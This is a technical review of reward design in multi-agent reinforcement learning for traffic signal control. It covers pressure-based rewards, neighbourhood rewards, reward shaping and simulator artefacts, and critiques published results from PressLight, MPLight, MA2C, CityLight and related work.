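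Zhang and colleagues tested the method in SUMO on two intersections 300 metres apart. They compared it with independent Q-learning using a neural network, an actor-critic method and a cooperative method that shares neighbours' information. The reward was negative and based on waiting vehicles, so scores closer to zero are better. At a spillback rate of 0.5, the new method scored about −18,000 at the 600th training episode, compared with about −21,000 for independent Q-learning and −22,000 for actor-critic. At a rate of 0.3, the new method scored about −17,000 around the 400th episode and the cooperative method about −18,000.

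These figures come from single points on fluctuating learning curves, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. It also reports that the new method did better at every spillback rate, including zero. Without spillback, the switch should at most make learning faster, so some of the advantage may come from another part of the method, such as training more often on experiences it had predicted badly. Running the same network with all four blocks updated at every step would show whether the switch itself helps.

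### When the simulator removes the jam

A simulator can hide gridlock by taking stuck cars off the road. By default, SUMO "teleports" a car at the front of a queue once it has moved at less than 0.1 metres per second for 300 seconds. It places the car on the next road of its route if there is room. Otherwise, it holds the car outside the network, moves it along its route at the average speed of traffic there, and checks for room one road further on. A car that reaches the end of its route while outside the network never returns to the road.

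In the example of the four full roads, real gridlock would last until someone intervened. In SUMO, the first car on one of the roads disappears after five minutes. The space it leaves may be enough to get the whole block moving again, so the gridlock would last only a few minutes.

Removing stuck cars from the simulation can distort the results in favour of the worse controller, because the one that causes more gridlock has more cars removed. A reward that counts queued cars also improves each time the simulator removes one. A controller is unlikely to learn to exploit this, since the 300-second wait before removal spans 60 five-second decisions and a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to a gain that far ahead. But the final queue lengths and delays may still look better than they should.

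A reply on SUMO's mailing list, in the thread *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), suggests tolerating removals in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic, though its author knows of no studies on the question. Another thread, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, mentions a limit of one car in 250 for a simulation of Berlin. Even the stricter limit could hide a gridlock, because it allows up to nine removals in a run with 10,000 cars, and one or two may be enough to open a closed loop.

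A better check, also recommended in the second thread, is to change the waiting time before removal and see whether the results change. Users can turn removal off by setting the time to a negative number. If a jam then never clears, the controller may not be the cause, because badly modelled lane connections or rights of way can also stop traffic permanently. SUMO's documentation describes gridlock as rather common in congested scenarios.

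Neither Gregoire's group nor Zhang's reports how many cars SUMO removed in its experiments. If removal was enabled, ordinary max pressure may have performed even worse in heavy traffic than the published curves suggest. Results from CityFlow also need to be checked for how the simulator handles cars that cannot enter a full road, and whether the reported travel times include drivers still waiting to enter the network when the simulation ends.

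## Pressure as a learned reward in PressLight

Max pressure chooses a phase by comparing the queue at the signal with the queue on the road ahead. PressLight, a learned controller from 2019, puts a similar comparison into the reward. Sending cars into a crowded road can then lower a signal's score, so the signal can learn to hold them back even though it still learns alone. Many later controllers have used the same kind of reward, but it gives a completely jammed intersection the same score as an empty one.

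### Observation, action and reward

In *PressLight*, Wei, Chen and colleagues control each intersection with a neural network trained by Q-learning. The controller observes the current phase, the number of vehicles on each exiting lane, and the number on each third of every entering lane. An intersection with 12 entering and 12 exiting lanes therefore has 48 counts. The controller's action is to choose the next phase from four: straight on or left, for either pair of opposite directions.

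The pressure of a movement from lane l to lane m compares how full the two lanes are:

w(l,m) = x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m)

Here x is the number of vehicles on a lane and x_max is the number it can hold. The pressure of the intersection adds up the absolute values for all movements, and the reward is minus that sum:

P = Σ |w(l,m)|, r = −P

Suppose every lane can hold 40 cars. Twenty cars are waiting to go east–west onto a lane with 18, and ten are waiting to go north–south onto a lane with 1. If five east–west cars cross and nothing else moves, the reward becomes −(8/40 + 9/40) = −0.425. If five north–south cars cross instead, it becomes −(2/40 + 1/40) = −0.075. The reward favours north–south, as max pressure does.

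However, the two methods use pressure differently. Max pressure calculates the pressure of each phase before choosing one, then picks the phase with the highest pressure. PressLight calculates the pressure of the whole intersection after the choice, including the movements at red, and gives a higher reward the closer that pressure is to zero. It therefore penalizes negative pressure as much as positive pressure of the same size.

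### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Wei and colleagues give two theorems meant to show that the best policy under this reward keeps queues bounded. The first assumes that roads never fill up. To prove it, they cite the stability result for max pressure, define the learned policy as the one with the highest long-run return, and assert that stability still holds when each queue is divided by its lane's capacity. They never show that the learned policy chooses the phase with the highest pressure or reduces long queues in some other way.

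An example shows why this step matters. Two queues, of 100 and 20 cars, each lead to an empty lane, and all four lanes have the same capacity. If five cars leave the longer queue, the difference between that queue and the lane it leads to falls from 100 to 90. If five leave the shorter queue, the difference falls from 20 to 10, so the immediate reward is the same. If six cars could leave the shorter queue, the difference would fall by 12, and serving that queue would earn the higher immediate reward. Max pressure would still serve the longer queue, which scores 5 × 100 = 500, against 6 × 20 = 120 for the shorter one.

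A controller that looks far enough ahead may serve the long queue in time. But the stability proof depends on giving long queues extra weight at every step, and a sum of absolute differences doesn't do that.

Wei and colleagues want the controller to depart from max pressure, which they call greedy because it ignores later consequences. With the same phases and timing, a learned policy can beat max pressure only if it sometimes chooses a different phase. Such a policy may well be stable, but its stability needs a separate proof.

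The second theorem allows the main road to fill up but assumes unlimited room on the side streets. When the main road ahead is full, movements into it have negative pressure and movements into side streets have positive pressure, so the signal should stop sending vehicles onto the main road. This argument uses the sign of the pressure, which the reward discards. Because of the assumption about side streets, the theorem also doesn't cover an intersection where every road is full.

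### Results on main roads

Wei and colleagues tested PressLight in CityFlow, mostly on single main roads with their side streets. On Beaver Avenue in State College, Pennsylvania, travel time averaged 92 seconds under PressLight, 223 under max pressure and 339 under IntelliLight, an earlier learned controller whose reward mixes several local measures. On a three-by-three grid with steady heavy traffic, the averages were 251, 540 and 283 seconds, respectively.

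In a simpler test with steady one-way traffic, the best plan is known to be a green wave, in which each signal turns green about 30 seconds after the one before. PressLight's signals learned this delay without exchanging messages.

The PressLight paper also changes the observation and the reward separately, which few papers do. The table gives average travel times in seconds on a main road with six signals.

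| Version | Steady heavy traffic | Heavy traffic with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward, sees entering lanes | 233 | 258 |
| Also sees exiting lanes | 202 | 281 |
| Also sees where cars are on each lane | 200 | 196 |
| Pressure replaces the mixed reward | 160 | 185 |

In steady traffic, the new reward accounts for 40 of the 73 seconds saved. In traffic with a peak, it accounts for only 12 of 74, so most of that improvement came from better information. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the 12-second difference could be due to chance.

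### MPLight and 2,510 signals

*Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to large road networks under the name MPLight. All the signals share one neural network, which learns from their combined experience. Its design, taken from the earlier controller FRAP, compares competing phases in a way that works for intersections of different shapes. Each signal observes its current phase and the pressure of 12 movements, and chooses among eight phases every 10 seconds.

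MPLight also simplifies the reward, making it the negative of the absolute difference between the total number of cars queueing on the entering lanes and the total on the exiting lanes. In the paper's example, 12 cars are queueing on the entering lanes and 4 on the exiting lanes, so the reward is −8.

Chen and colleagues tested it on a model of Manhattan with 2,510 signals and traffic scaled up from taxi records, in simulations of 30 minutes:

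| Controller | Average travel time (seconds) | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 974 | 1,940 |
| Max pressure | 498 | 2,143 |
| PressLight | 600 | 3,447 |
| FRAP | 513 | 6,346 |
| MPLight | 473 | 6,932 |

MPLight did best on both measures, and the test showed that this kind of learning can run on thousands of signals. Max pressure had a shorter average travel time than FRAP but completed only a third as many trips. The average therefore seems to leave out much of the delay, perhaps that of cars still on the road or waiting to enter when the simulation ended.

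Replacing pressure with queue length in PressLight's reward raised its travel time from 600 to 654 seconds. Adding pressure to FRAP, which produces MPLight, cut travel time by 8%, but this changed the observation as well as the reward. A third controller improved by only 1%.

### When every road is full

If every lane is full, each movement in PressLight's formula has a pressure of 1 − 1 = 0. The intersection's pressure is then 0 and so is the reward, which is the highest possible because the reward can never be positive.

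Zhao, Hu and Wang (2021), in *PDLight*, noticed that ordinary pressure ignores how much room is left on the road ahead. Their reward is minus the sum, over all movements, of

N_in · (1 − N_out/N_max)

where N_in and N_out are the numbers of cars on the entering and exiting lanes and N_max is the exiting lane's capacity. This formula would make sense for ranking phases, because a blocked movement gets no weight. As a penalty it has the opposite effect, since the penalty vanishes when the road ahead fills up. Each car that crosses lowers the penalty twice, once by leaving the queue and once by taking up space on the next road.

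The table compares the rewards at an intersection with 12 movements, each with its own entering and exiting lane. Every lane holds 40 stationary cars.

| Cars on each entering lane | Cars on each exiting lane | PressLight | MPLight | PDLight | Minus queue length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| 10 | 20 | −3 | −120 | −60 | −120 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −120 | −240 |
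| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −480 |

All three pressure rewards reach their maximum in a total jam. The PressLight and MPLight rewards also reach it when the roads are only half full, provided that the entering and exiting queues match. With 20 cars on each exiting lane, these two rewards increase if the entering queues grow from 10 to 20 cars.

Such a reward also gives little incentive to clear a jam. Suppose ten cars leave one of the full exiting lanes in PressLight. Letting five waiting cars into it makes the waiting lane and the exiting lane equally full again, at 35 cars each. Letting ten in would use the space better, but the immediate reward would be lower.

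The danger is that once congestion has spread, the reward no longer indicates a problem. This does not mean that training leads signals to create jams. A controller would usually pass through many low-scoring states before every lane was full, and it cannot fill the next road if the signal there keeps clearing it.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three rewards by using each to train CoLight, a controller whose signals share information through a neural network. With every green fixed at 10 seconds, the average travel time on a New York network with 48 signals was 178 seconds with queue length as the reward, 849 with PressLight's pressure and 177 with PDLight's reward. In Hangzhou the times were 359, 390 and 341 seconds. Pressure also did worse than queue length on the other two datasets, contrary to Chen and colleagues' result for the larger Manhattan network. When green times varied with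 traffic, pressure still did worse on three of the four datasets, but it did better in Hangzhou, at 381 seconds against 418 for queue length. PDLight's reward did well despite its flaw, perhaps because roads seldom filled up.

### Potential-based shaping

PressLight replaces the reward, so it can change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied a kind of reward shaping that cannot do this. The designer keeps the original reward and adds

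F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns a number to every state, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. For example, Φ could be minus the number of waiting cars, so that the controller gets immediate credit when a queue shrinks.

Over a whole run, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a run that ends after a fixed time, the final potential must be zero for exact cancellation. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environments.

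The same cancellation prevents shaping from repairing a misaligned reward. In the earlier example, signal A saves its own drivers 5 vehicle-minutes by extending its green but delays drivers at B by 8. If Φ is minus the queue at B and the extension sends six cars there, then with γ = 0.9, A's controller immediately loses 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points. If the queue clears in the next step, the controller gains 6 points, which discounting reduces to 5.4. The penalty and the later credit cancel, so the extension still raises A's reward by 5.

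Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to several learners, showing that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If the other signals' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of A's policies by the same amount, so A's best responses stay the same. This holds for every signal, even if each has its own potential, so the equilibria do not change.

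Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the signals reach. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can improve the final joint policy as well as speed up learning. It might therefore lead signals to better timings that were already an equilibrium, but it cannot make a cooperative choice stable if A's own reward favours abandoning it.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with different value estimates, so using a good potential is like starting the controller with better estimates.

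A recent experiment suggests how much easier learning can become. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers for one intersection in SUMO. One reward was minus the waiting time w, and another was the reduction in waiting time since the last step. The second can be written as

w − w′ = [w − γw′] − (1 − γ)w′

The bracket is a shaping term with Φ = −w, and the rest is the first reward multiplied by a constant. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies, apart from effects at the end of each 1,000-second run. Yet the controller trained on waiting time let 381 vehicles through, with an average queue of 80, while the one trained on the reduction let 656 through, with an average queue of 14. The difference must come almost entirely from how well the controllers learned, although the smaller scale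 of the second reward may have helped as much as the shaping.

### Queue length and travel time

Even at a single intersection, queue length is only a quick substitute for travel time. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that the two objectives are equivalent under simple conditions.

Their proof counts each second that a car waits. A queue of five cars adds five such seconds every second, so adding up the queue over time gives the total waiting time of all cars. If N cars pass through in a period of length τ and the average queue is q̄, then

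average travel time = τ·q̄/N + ℓ/μ

where ℓ is the length of the road and μ is the speed of free-flowing traffic. With 100 cars, 600 seconds and an average queue of 5, each car waits 30 seconds on average. If driving the length of the road takes another 30 seconds, the average travel time is 60 seconds.

The derivation sets the discount factor to 1 and follows a fixed group of cars until all have passed. PressLight's training instead uses a default discount factor of 0.8 with a decision every five seconds, so a queue 50 seconds from now counts only about a tenth as much as one now. Cars that crawl instead of stopping also lose time without counting as queued.

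In their tests with steady traffic at one intersection, cars took 32 seconds on average when the reward was queue length, 37 when it was waiting time and 106 when it was delay. Adding other measures to queue length did not help.

Queue length can also stand in for travel time across a network if the queues on all its roads are counted. This does not hold for one signal's queues alone, because signal A can shorten its own queue by lengthening signal B's by more. Zheng and colleagues' result therefore supports using queue length as a substitute for travel time, but does not support rewarding each signal only for its own queue.

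### HiLight's two levels

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchically and Cooperatively Learning Traffic Signal Control*, argue that queue length, waiting time, delay and pressure can all diverge from average travel time. In their controller, HiLight, three lower-level policies learn to reduce queue length, waiting time and delay at the intersection. Every 50 time steps, a higher-level policy chooses which of them runs the signal. Its reward combines the average time vehicles spend around the intersection with the same measure for a larger area that includes the neighbouring intersections.

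The table gives average travel times in seconds on four real road networks, one of them with both weekday and weekend traffic. The results for learned controllers are averages of three training runs.

| Method | Jinan | Hangzhou | Manhattan | Shenzhen, weekday | Shenzhen, weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 397 | 352 | 443 | 3,838 | 3,873 |
| PressLight | 382 | 425 | 1,369 | 2,220 | 1,444 |
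| Independent learner, own queue length | 381 | 386 | 292 | 531 | 665 |
| Two levels, local travel time only | 346 | 343 | 271 | 395 | 440 |
| Two levels, neighbourhood time only | 485 | 516 | 412 | 574 | 453 |
| Two levels, both with equal weight | 313 | 260 | 262 | 379 | 285 |
| HiLight | 290 | 252 | 251 | 337 | 223 |

An independent learner rewarded only for its own queue did at least as well as PressLight everywhere, and far better in Manhattan and Shenzhen. Xu and colleagues suggest that PressLight works mainly on single main roads, where most of its original tests took place. They also made every learned controller follow a fixed order of phases, although PressLight was designed to choose phases freely. The max-pressure results for Shenzhen are hard to interpret because only 26 vehicles finished their trips on the weekday.

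Rewarding local travel time instead of queue length helped most in Shenzhen, where the road network is irregular. Adding neighbourhood travel time helped further, but neighbourhood time alone did worse than local time on every network. The authors attribute this to neighbourhood time depending too much on what other signals do.

HiLight adjusts the weight on neighbourhood time during training, using a rule that favours cooperation less than the paper suggests. The rule picks the weight that improves the *local* objective fastest. If a change that would help the neighbours would hurt local traffic, as with A and B, the weight falls. In the paper's plots for Jinan, the weight becomes negative at five of the 12 intersections and reaches about −60 at one of them. A negative weight rewards the signal for longer travel times in the neighbourhood. HiLight still had shorter travel times than the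 version with equal weights, so the rule worked well in these tests, but it does not prevent a signal from improving local traffic at its neighbours' expense.

### Learning inside max pressure

Another approach keeps the max-pressure rule and uses learning to adjust parts of it. Al Asif and colleagues describe a controller by Wang and colleagues (2022) that accounts for the time lost when a signal changes phase. Its switching curve sets how much more pressure another phase needs before the signal switches to it. Wang and colleagues proved that a theoretical version has maximum stability, then used reinforcement learning to tune the curve and the pressure weights in a practical version.

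Zhu and Tan (2026) combine several kinds of pressure and let a learning program adjust the combination. According to Al Asif and colleagues, this design keeps the max-pressure structure and its stability guarantee. When a guarantee covers every combination the program may choose, a poor choice can lengthen trips but cannot make queues grow without limit under feasible demand. The guarantee still depends on the usual assumptions about routes and road capacity.

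In a design by Amit Agarwal and colleagues (2024), max pressure determines the order of the phases and a learned policy sets how long each one lasts. Al Asif and colleagues also suggest future research on letting a learned policy choose phases freely within limits that enforce stability.

In other recent work on rewards, Mundane and colleagues mainly propose rewarding the average momentum (mass times speed) of vehicles near the intersection, so that stopping a bus lowers the reward more than stopping a car. When all vehicles had equal mass, this reward let 664 vehicles through, compared with 654 for a queue-length reward, and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 15%. Average waiting time was longer, at 17 seconds instead of 9, though it varied widely between runs.

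The same experiment shows again that travel time can be a misleading measure. The controller trained on waiting time had the shortest average travel time, 23 seconds, but let through little more than half as many vehicles as the others. The average probably covered only completed trips, which would leave out the drivers stuck in that controller's long queues.

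## Rewards and information shared between neighbours in the Monaco experiment

A pressure-based reward includes the queue on the next road. A neighbourhood reward also adds a weighted share of the neighbouring signals' rewards, so a delay that signal A causes at signal B lowers A's reward too. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, using a synthetic grid and a simulated part of Monaco. Their method performed best on both. However, the main method they compared it with was trained on the whole network's reward, so the experiment does not show how shared rewards compare with local ones.

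### Recent policies and discounted rewards

Chu and colleagues started from independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C). Each signal has an actor, which sets the probability of choosing each phase, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. Every signal observes traffic at its own intersection and the adjacent ones.

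The improved version, MA2C, also gives each signal its neighbours' recent policies, which are the probabilities they assigned to each of their phases one step earlier. If B's controller gave the main road a 90% chance of green five seconds ago, the chance is probably similar now, and A's controller can use that information. This is meant to make learning more stable, because when B's policy changes during training, A's input changes too, so A's controller can learn different responses to B's old and new behaviour.

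The other change concerns the reward. Signal i learns from

r̃ᵢ = Σⱼ α^d(i,j) · rⱼ

where rⱼ is the local reward of signal j, d(i,j) is the smallest number of roads between the two signals, and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the reward is purely local, and at α = 1 every signal receives the network's total. Chu and colleagues used α = 0.75, so an adjacent signal's reward has a weight of 0.75 and the reward of a signal two roads away has a weight of 0.56. MA2C also multiplies the traffic data from adjacent intersections by α.

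The local reward penalises both queues and waiting time on the grid, but only queues in Monaco. Leaving out waiting time makes the returns easier to estimate, but it also means the signals are not directly rewarded for reducing delay.

### Results on the grid and in Monaco

The grid has 25 identical intersections, and its main flows gradually reverse direction during the run. The Monaco network has 30 signals with two to six phases each. Each run simulates one hour of peak traffic with a decision every five seconds, and training took about 1,400 runs.

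The researchers compared MA2C with IA2C, two versions of independent Q-learning, and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars. On the grid, the average total reward was −414 for MA2C, −845 for IA2C, −972 for the greedy rule and −1,409 for Q-learning with a linear formula. Q-learning with a neural network learned nothing useful. The table gives the averages for Monaco.

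| Controller | Queue (vehicles) | Delay at intersections (s per vehicle) | Trips completed per second | Delay per trip (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA2C | 0.29 | 23.5 | 0.67 | 114 |
| IA2C | 0.52 | 60.7 | 0.62 | 165 |
| Greedy rule | 0.51 | 65.5 | 0.54 | 144 |
| Q-learning, linear | 1.19 | 100.3 | 0.44 | 207 |
| Q-learning, neural | 1.57 | 127.0 | 0.28 | 360 |

MA2C had by far the shortest queues and delays. IA2C's queues were about as long as the greedy rule's, and its delays per trip were longer.

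Chu and colleagues suggest that the centre of Monaco may have become congested under IA2C and the greedy rule because upstream signals maximised their own flows. This is plausible for the greedy rule, but the paper's equations train IA2C on the global reward, which gives a signal no incentive to clear its own queue at the centre's expense. IA2C more likely caused congestion because each signal had to learn the effect of its own actions from a reward that depended on all 30 intersections, most of which it could not see.

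### Which change did the work

MA2C adds both the neighbours' policies and the discount, and the 2019 experiment does not test them separately. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) came closer to separating them. It trained six methods on the same kind of grid and on a Monaco network of 28 signals, using the best of several values of the discount factor α for each method. Scores closer to zero are better.

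| Method | What signals exchange besides traffic data | Best α, grid | Best α, Monaco | Score, grid | Score, Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | −160 | −370 |
| FPrint | recent policies | 0.95 | 0.9 | −156 | −359 |
| ConseNet | critics, averaged during training | 0.9 | 0.9 | −188 | −529 |
| DIAL | learned messages, summed | 1.0 | 0.9 | −214 | −339 |
| CommNet | learned messages, averaged | 1.0 | 0.9 | −165 | −263 |
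| NeurComm | learned messages, kept separate, and recent policies | 1.0 | 1.0 | −136 | −226 |

Once both methods had a suitable discount α, adding the neighbours' policies improved IA2C's score by less than 3%. The discount seems to have mattered more. In tests of IA2C with α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a well-chosen value led to much better policies and steadier learning on both road networks. Most of MA2C's advantage in 2019 therefore probably came from discounting distant rewards, although the comparison between the two studies is indirect because the later one also changed the critic.

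The 2020 study tested no α below 0.6. Its results show that a slightly narrower reward can be easier to learn from than a global one, but not how well a purely local reward would have worked. Zhao and Li's Manhattan experiment did test a purely local reward, which gave only slightly longer queues.

A more recent rerun also found little benefit from the extra information. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, trained both methods on a five-by-five grid with 11 traffic patterns. The average queue was 112.9 vehicles for MA2C and 115.0 for IA2C. The paper gives one local reward formula for all its controllers, so this comparison probably tests the effect of the neighbours' policies without the discounted rewards. Further training on traffic patterns that the controllers handled badly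 made a larger difference. It cut the average queue from 112.9 to 94.9 for MA2C and from 94.5 to 16.7 for another method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). It also more than doubled the number of training steps, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the harder traffic.

MA2C's lead also shrank on another map. In *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which simulated 49 signals in Xi'an, the average trip delay was 253 seconds under MA2C, 278 under independent Q-learning, and 254 under a version of independent Q-learning that corrects for overestimated action values, though MA2C's results varied much less from run to run. The paper's own method, Co-DQL, reduced the delay to 178 seconds, but it changes the learning rule and the shared information as well as the reward.

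### How much weight B needs

In the example of signals A and B, extending A's green saves 5 vehicle-minutes at A and costs 8 at B. If B's reward has weight α, the extension changes A's score by

5 − 8α

This is negative only if α is greater than 0.625. At Chu and colleagues' value of 0.75, the extension scores −1, so A's controller would learn to avoid it.

The same α is too low if the harm occurs two intersections away. The harm is then weighted by 0.75² = 0.5625, so the reward for the extension is 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, although the network still loses 3 vehicle-minutes. With α = 0.9, the reward would discourage the extension if the harm occurred up to four intersections away, but not if it occurred five away.

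Delay discounts the harm further. If the extra cars take 30 seconds to reach B, the harm comes six decisions after the gain. With the Monaco experiment's discount factor of γ = 0.99, the harm keeps 94% of its value, and the extension still scores about −0.6. With γ = 0.9, the harm keeps only 53%, and the extension scores +1.8. A method called γ-Reward addresses this delay by correcting the reward for an action using stored experience of what happened later at neighbouring intersections.

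Discounting can also discourage helpful actions. Suppose a different change adds 5 vehicle-minutes of delay for A's drivers and removes 6 for B's. Total delay falls by 1 vehicle-minute, but at α = 0.75 A's score falls by 0.5.

Some designs average the neighbours' rewards, so that a signal with four neighbours does not give them more total weight than a signal with two. If A has four neighbours and only B suffers, the extension scores

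5 − α · (8 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 5 − 2α

Even at α = 1 this is +3. The weight would have to exceed 2.5 to make the extension unattractive, or 1.25 with only two neighbours. Averaging works as intended if A's action harms all its neighbours equally, since the threshold is then 5/8 again. But a longer green for one direction mainly sends cars down one road, so the harm will often fall on one neighbour.

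Co-DQL has this problem too. It multiplies the sum of the neighbours' rewards by 1/n, where n is the number of neighbours, which is the same as averaging them with a weight of 1.

### CityLight in Jinan and Beijing

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CityLight*, used an averaged neighbourhood reward to train signals for whole cities:

rᵢ + α · (average of rⱼ over adjacent signals j)

Here r is based on average queue length. For intersections of similar size, the example of A and B fits the formula of Zeng and colleagues exactly, so no weight α up to 1 would make A's controller give up the extension. They treat α as tunable, so a designer could set it above 1. That would correct the choice at A, but it would also give too much weight to any harm that A's neighbours share.

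All the signals in CityLight share one neural network. Real intersections differ in their layout and order of phases, so CityLight puts the phases into a common order. It then encodes how traffic at each neighbour relates to traffic at the signal, including the distance between them and the number of connecting lanes. Zeng and colleagues simulated one hour of the morning rush at 3,930 intersections in Jinan and 13,952 in Beijing. The table gives completed trips and average travel time in seconds, each as the mean of three runs.

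| Controller | Jinan, trips | Jinan, time | Beijing, trips | Beijing, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 33,681 | 1,605 | 60,615 | 1,134 |
| Max pressure | 2,492 | 2,052 | 15,563 | 1,567 |
| Adjusted max pressure | 33,367 | 1,602 | 64,613 | 1,090 |
| MPLight | 30,476 | 1,633 | 60,652 | 1,146 |
| Advanced-MPLight | 33,800 | 1,609 | 64,764 | 1,088 |
| CityLight | 36,742 | 1,554 | 70,451 | 1,030 |

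CityLight completed about 9% more trips than the best alternative in each city. When trained in Jinan and tested in Beijing, it completed 66,116 trips, still more than any alternative trained in Beijing. Ordinary max pressure completed less than a tenth as many trips as fixed timing in Jinan. An adjusted version nearly matched fixed timing, so the failure may be due as much to how the researchers applied the rule to irregular intersections as to the rule itself.

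The neighbourhood reward contributed little to CityLight's lead. Removing it lowered the number of completed trips by 1.28%, while removing any one of three parts that process information about neighbours lowered it by 1.66% to 2.23%. Averaging may have diluted the harm to neighbours so much that the reward rarely changed a decision. Alternatively, the signals may have had few opportunities to gain at a neighbour's expense, which would fit Zhao and Li's result. Testing a sum of the neighbours' rewards instead of an average could help distinguish these explanations.

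### When a reward covers too much

Raising α counts more of the harm, but it also brings in more noise. Suppose the rewards of all 25 signals on the grid fluctuate equally and independently of one another. With a global reward, the score that the central signal learns from has 25 times the variance of its own reward. With α = 0.75 the factor is

1 + 4(0.75²) + 8(0.75⁴) + 8(0.75⁶) + 4(0.75⁸) ≈ 7.6

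because four signals are one road away, eight are two away, eight are three away and four are four away. The central signal would then need about a third as many trials to measure the effect of its action on its own traffic equally well. Real queues rise and fall together, so the actual ratio would differ. For a global reward covering all of CityLight's Beijing network, the same calculation gives a factor of almost 14,000.

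Information can make some of this noise predictable. If a controller receives data showing that a distant road is already jammed, its critic can predict a low score, and training won't attribute that score to the signal's latest action. This may explain why the best α in the 2020 Monaco experiment was 0.9 for methods that used data only from adjacent signals, and 1 for NeurComm, which relays information from signal to signal. The designer therefore has to choose the range of the reward and the range of the information together.

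The Monaco experiment also shows a limit of sharing rewards. Delay at intersections rose quickly under the methods with learned messages, even though their queues were short. According to Chu, Chinchali and Katti, these controllers blocked short roads at the edge of the network, which kept cars out of the network and added only a small queue. The penalty for such a road stops growing once it is full. NeurComm's signals already shared the full network reward, so a larger α could not have fixed this. The reward would also have to count drivers outside the network.

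A fully shared reward can be practical when there are few signals. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) trained nine signals on a grid based on central Athens, using the sum of their local rewards as a single team reward. Each local reward includes a bonus for average speed and a penalty for queues. All nine signals use the same policy, which learns from their combined experience. Training covered 7,500 hours of simulated traffic.

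The researchers then trained the signals further on mixtures of traffic patterns chosen to cause long delays. Across nine test patterns, the average queue fell from about 73 vehicles to 40, without any change in the reward. The study did not test local rewards, so it cannot show whether the team reward helped. The sum is also only a rough measure of travel time. The speed bonus depends on average speed, so fast traffic on a nearly empty approach can earn as much as fast traffic on a busy one.

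### CoLight shares information but keeps the local reward

CoLight, from 2019, bases each signal's reward on its own queue length and shares only information between neighbours. Xu and colleagues describe it as using data from neighbouring intersections to optimise queue length. It combines these data using attention, in which a neural network learns how relevant each neighbour is to the current decision. The network scores each neighbour, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted sum of the neighbours' data to estimate the value of each phase. For example, if a large group of cars is approaching from the west, the western neighbour might get a weight of 0.7 while three others get 0.1 each.

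Attention can help A's controller prepare for cars from upstream. It can also show that B's road is full, but this doesn't change A's reward for the extension. Attention weights determine how much a signal uses its neighbours' data, whereas how much harm to those neighbours counts depends on the weight α in a neighbourhood reward.

Zeng and colleagues tested CoLight on three of their smaller maps. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, with 97 intersections, it completed 6,661 trips, compared with 6,076 under fixed timing and 7,702 under CityLight. In central Beijing, with 885 intersections, it completed 18,584 trips, almost the same number as fixed timing. They did not run it on the full cities because their version gave each intersection a separate neural network, which would have needed too much memory.

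In *FGLight*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) also use attention to learn from neighbours. They report faster and more stable learning, with a greater advantage on more complex road networks.

### Regional managers

Ma and Wu (2020), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, divide the network into regions and add a second level of control. In their design, FMA2C, each region has a manager, which is another learning program, and each signal is a worker.

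In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), the manager observes the flows into and out of its region and chooses a goal, such as a direction in which traffic should flow. The manager's reward reflects how much traffic gets through and how freely it moves. A worker observes approaching cars, waiting times and its neighbours' recent policies, then chooses a phase.

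A worker's reward includes a bonus for following the goal. *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control* (2022) writes it as

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ + σ(oᵢ, g)

where oᵢ is the worker's observation, g is the manager's goal and σ measures how well they match. If the manager at A and B wants less traffic on the main road, A's worker gives up the extension only if doing so raises the bonus by more than 5. A very large bonus would make the worker follow the goal even when local traffic gave it good reason not to.

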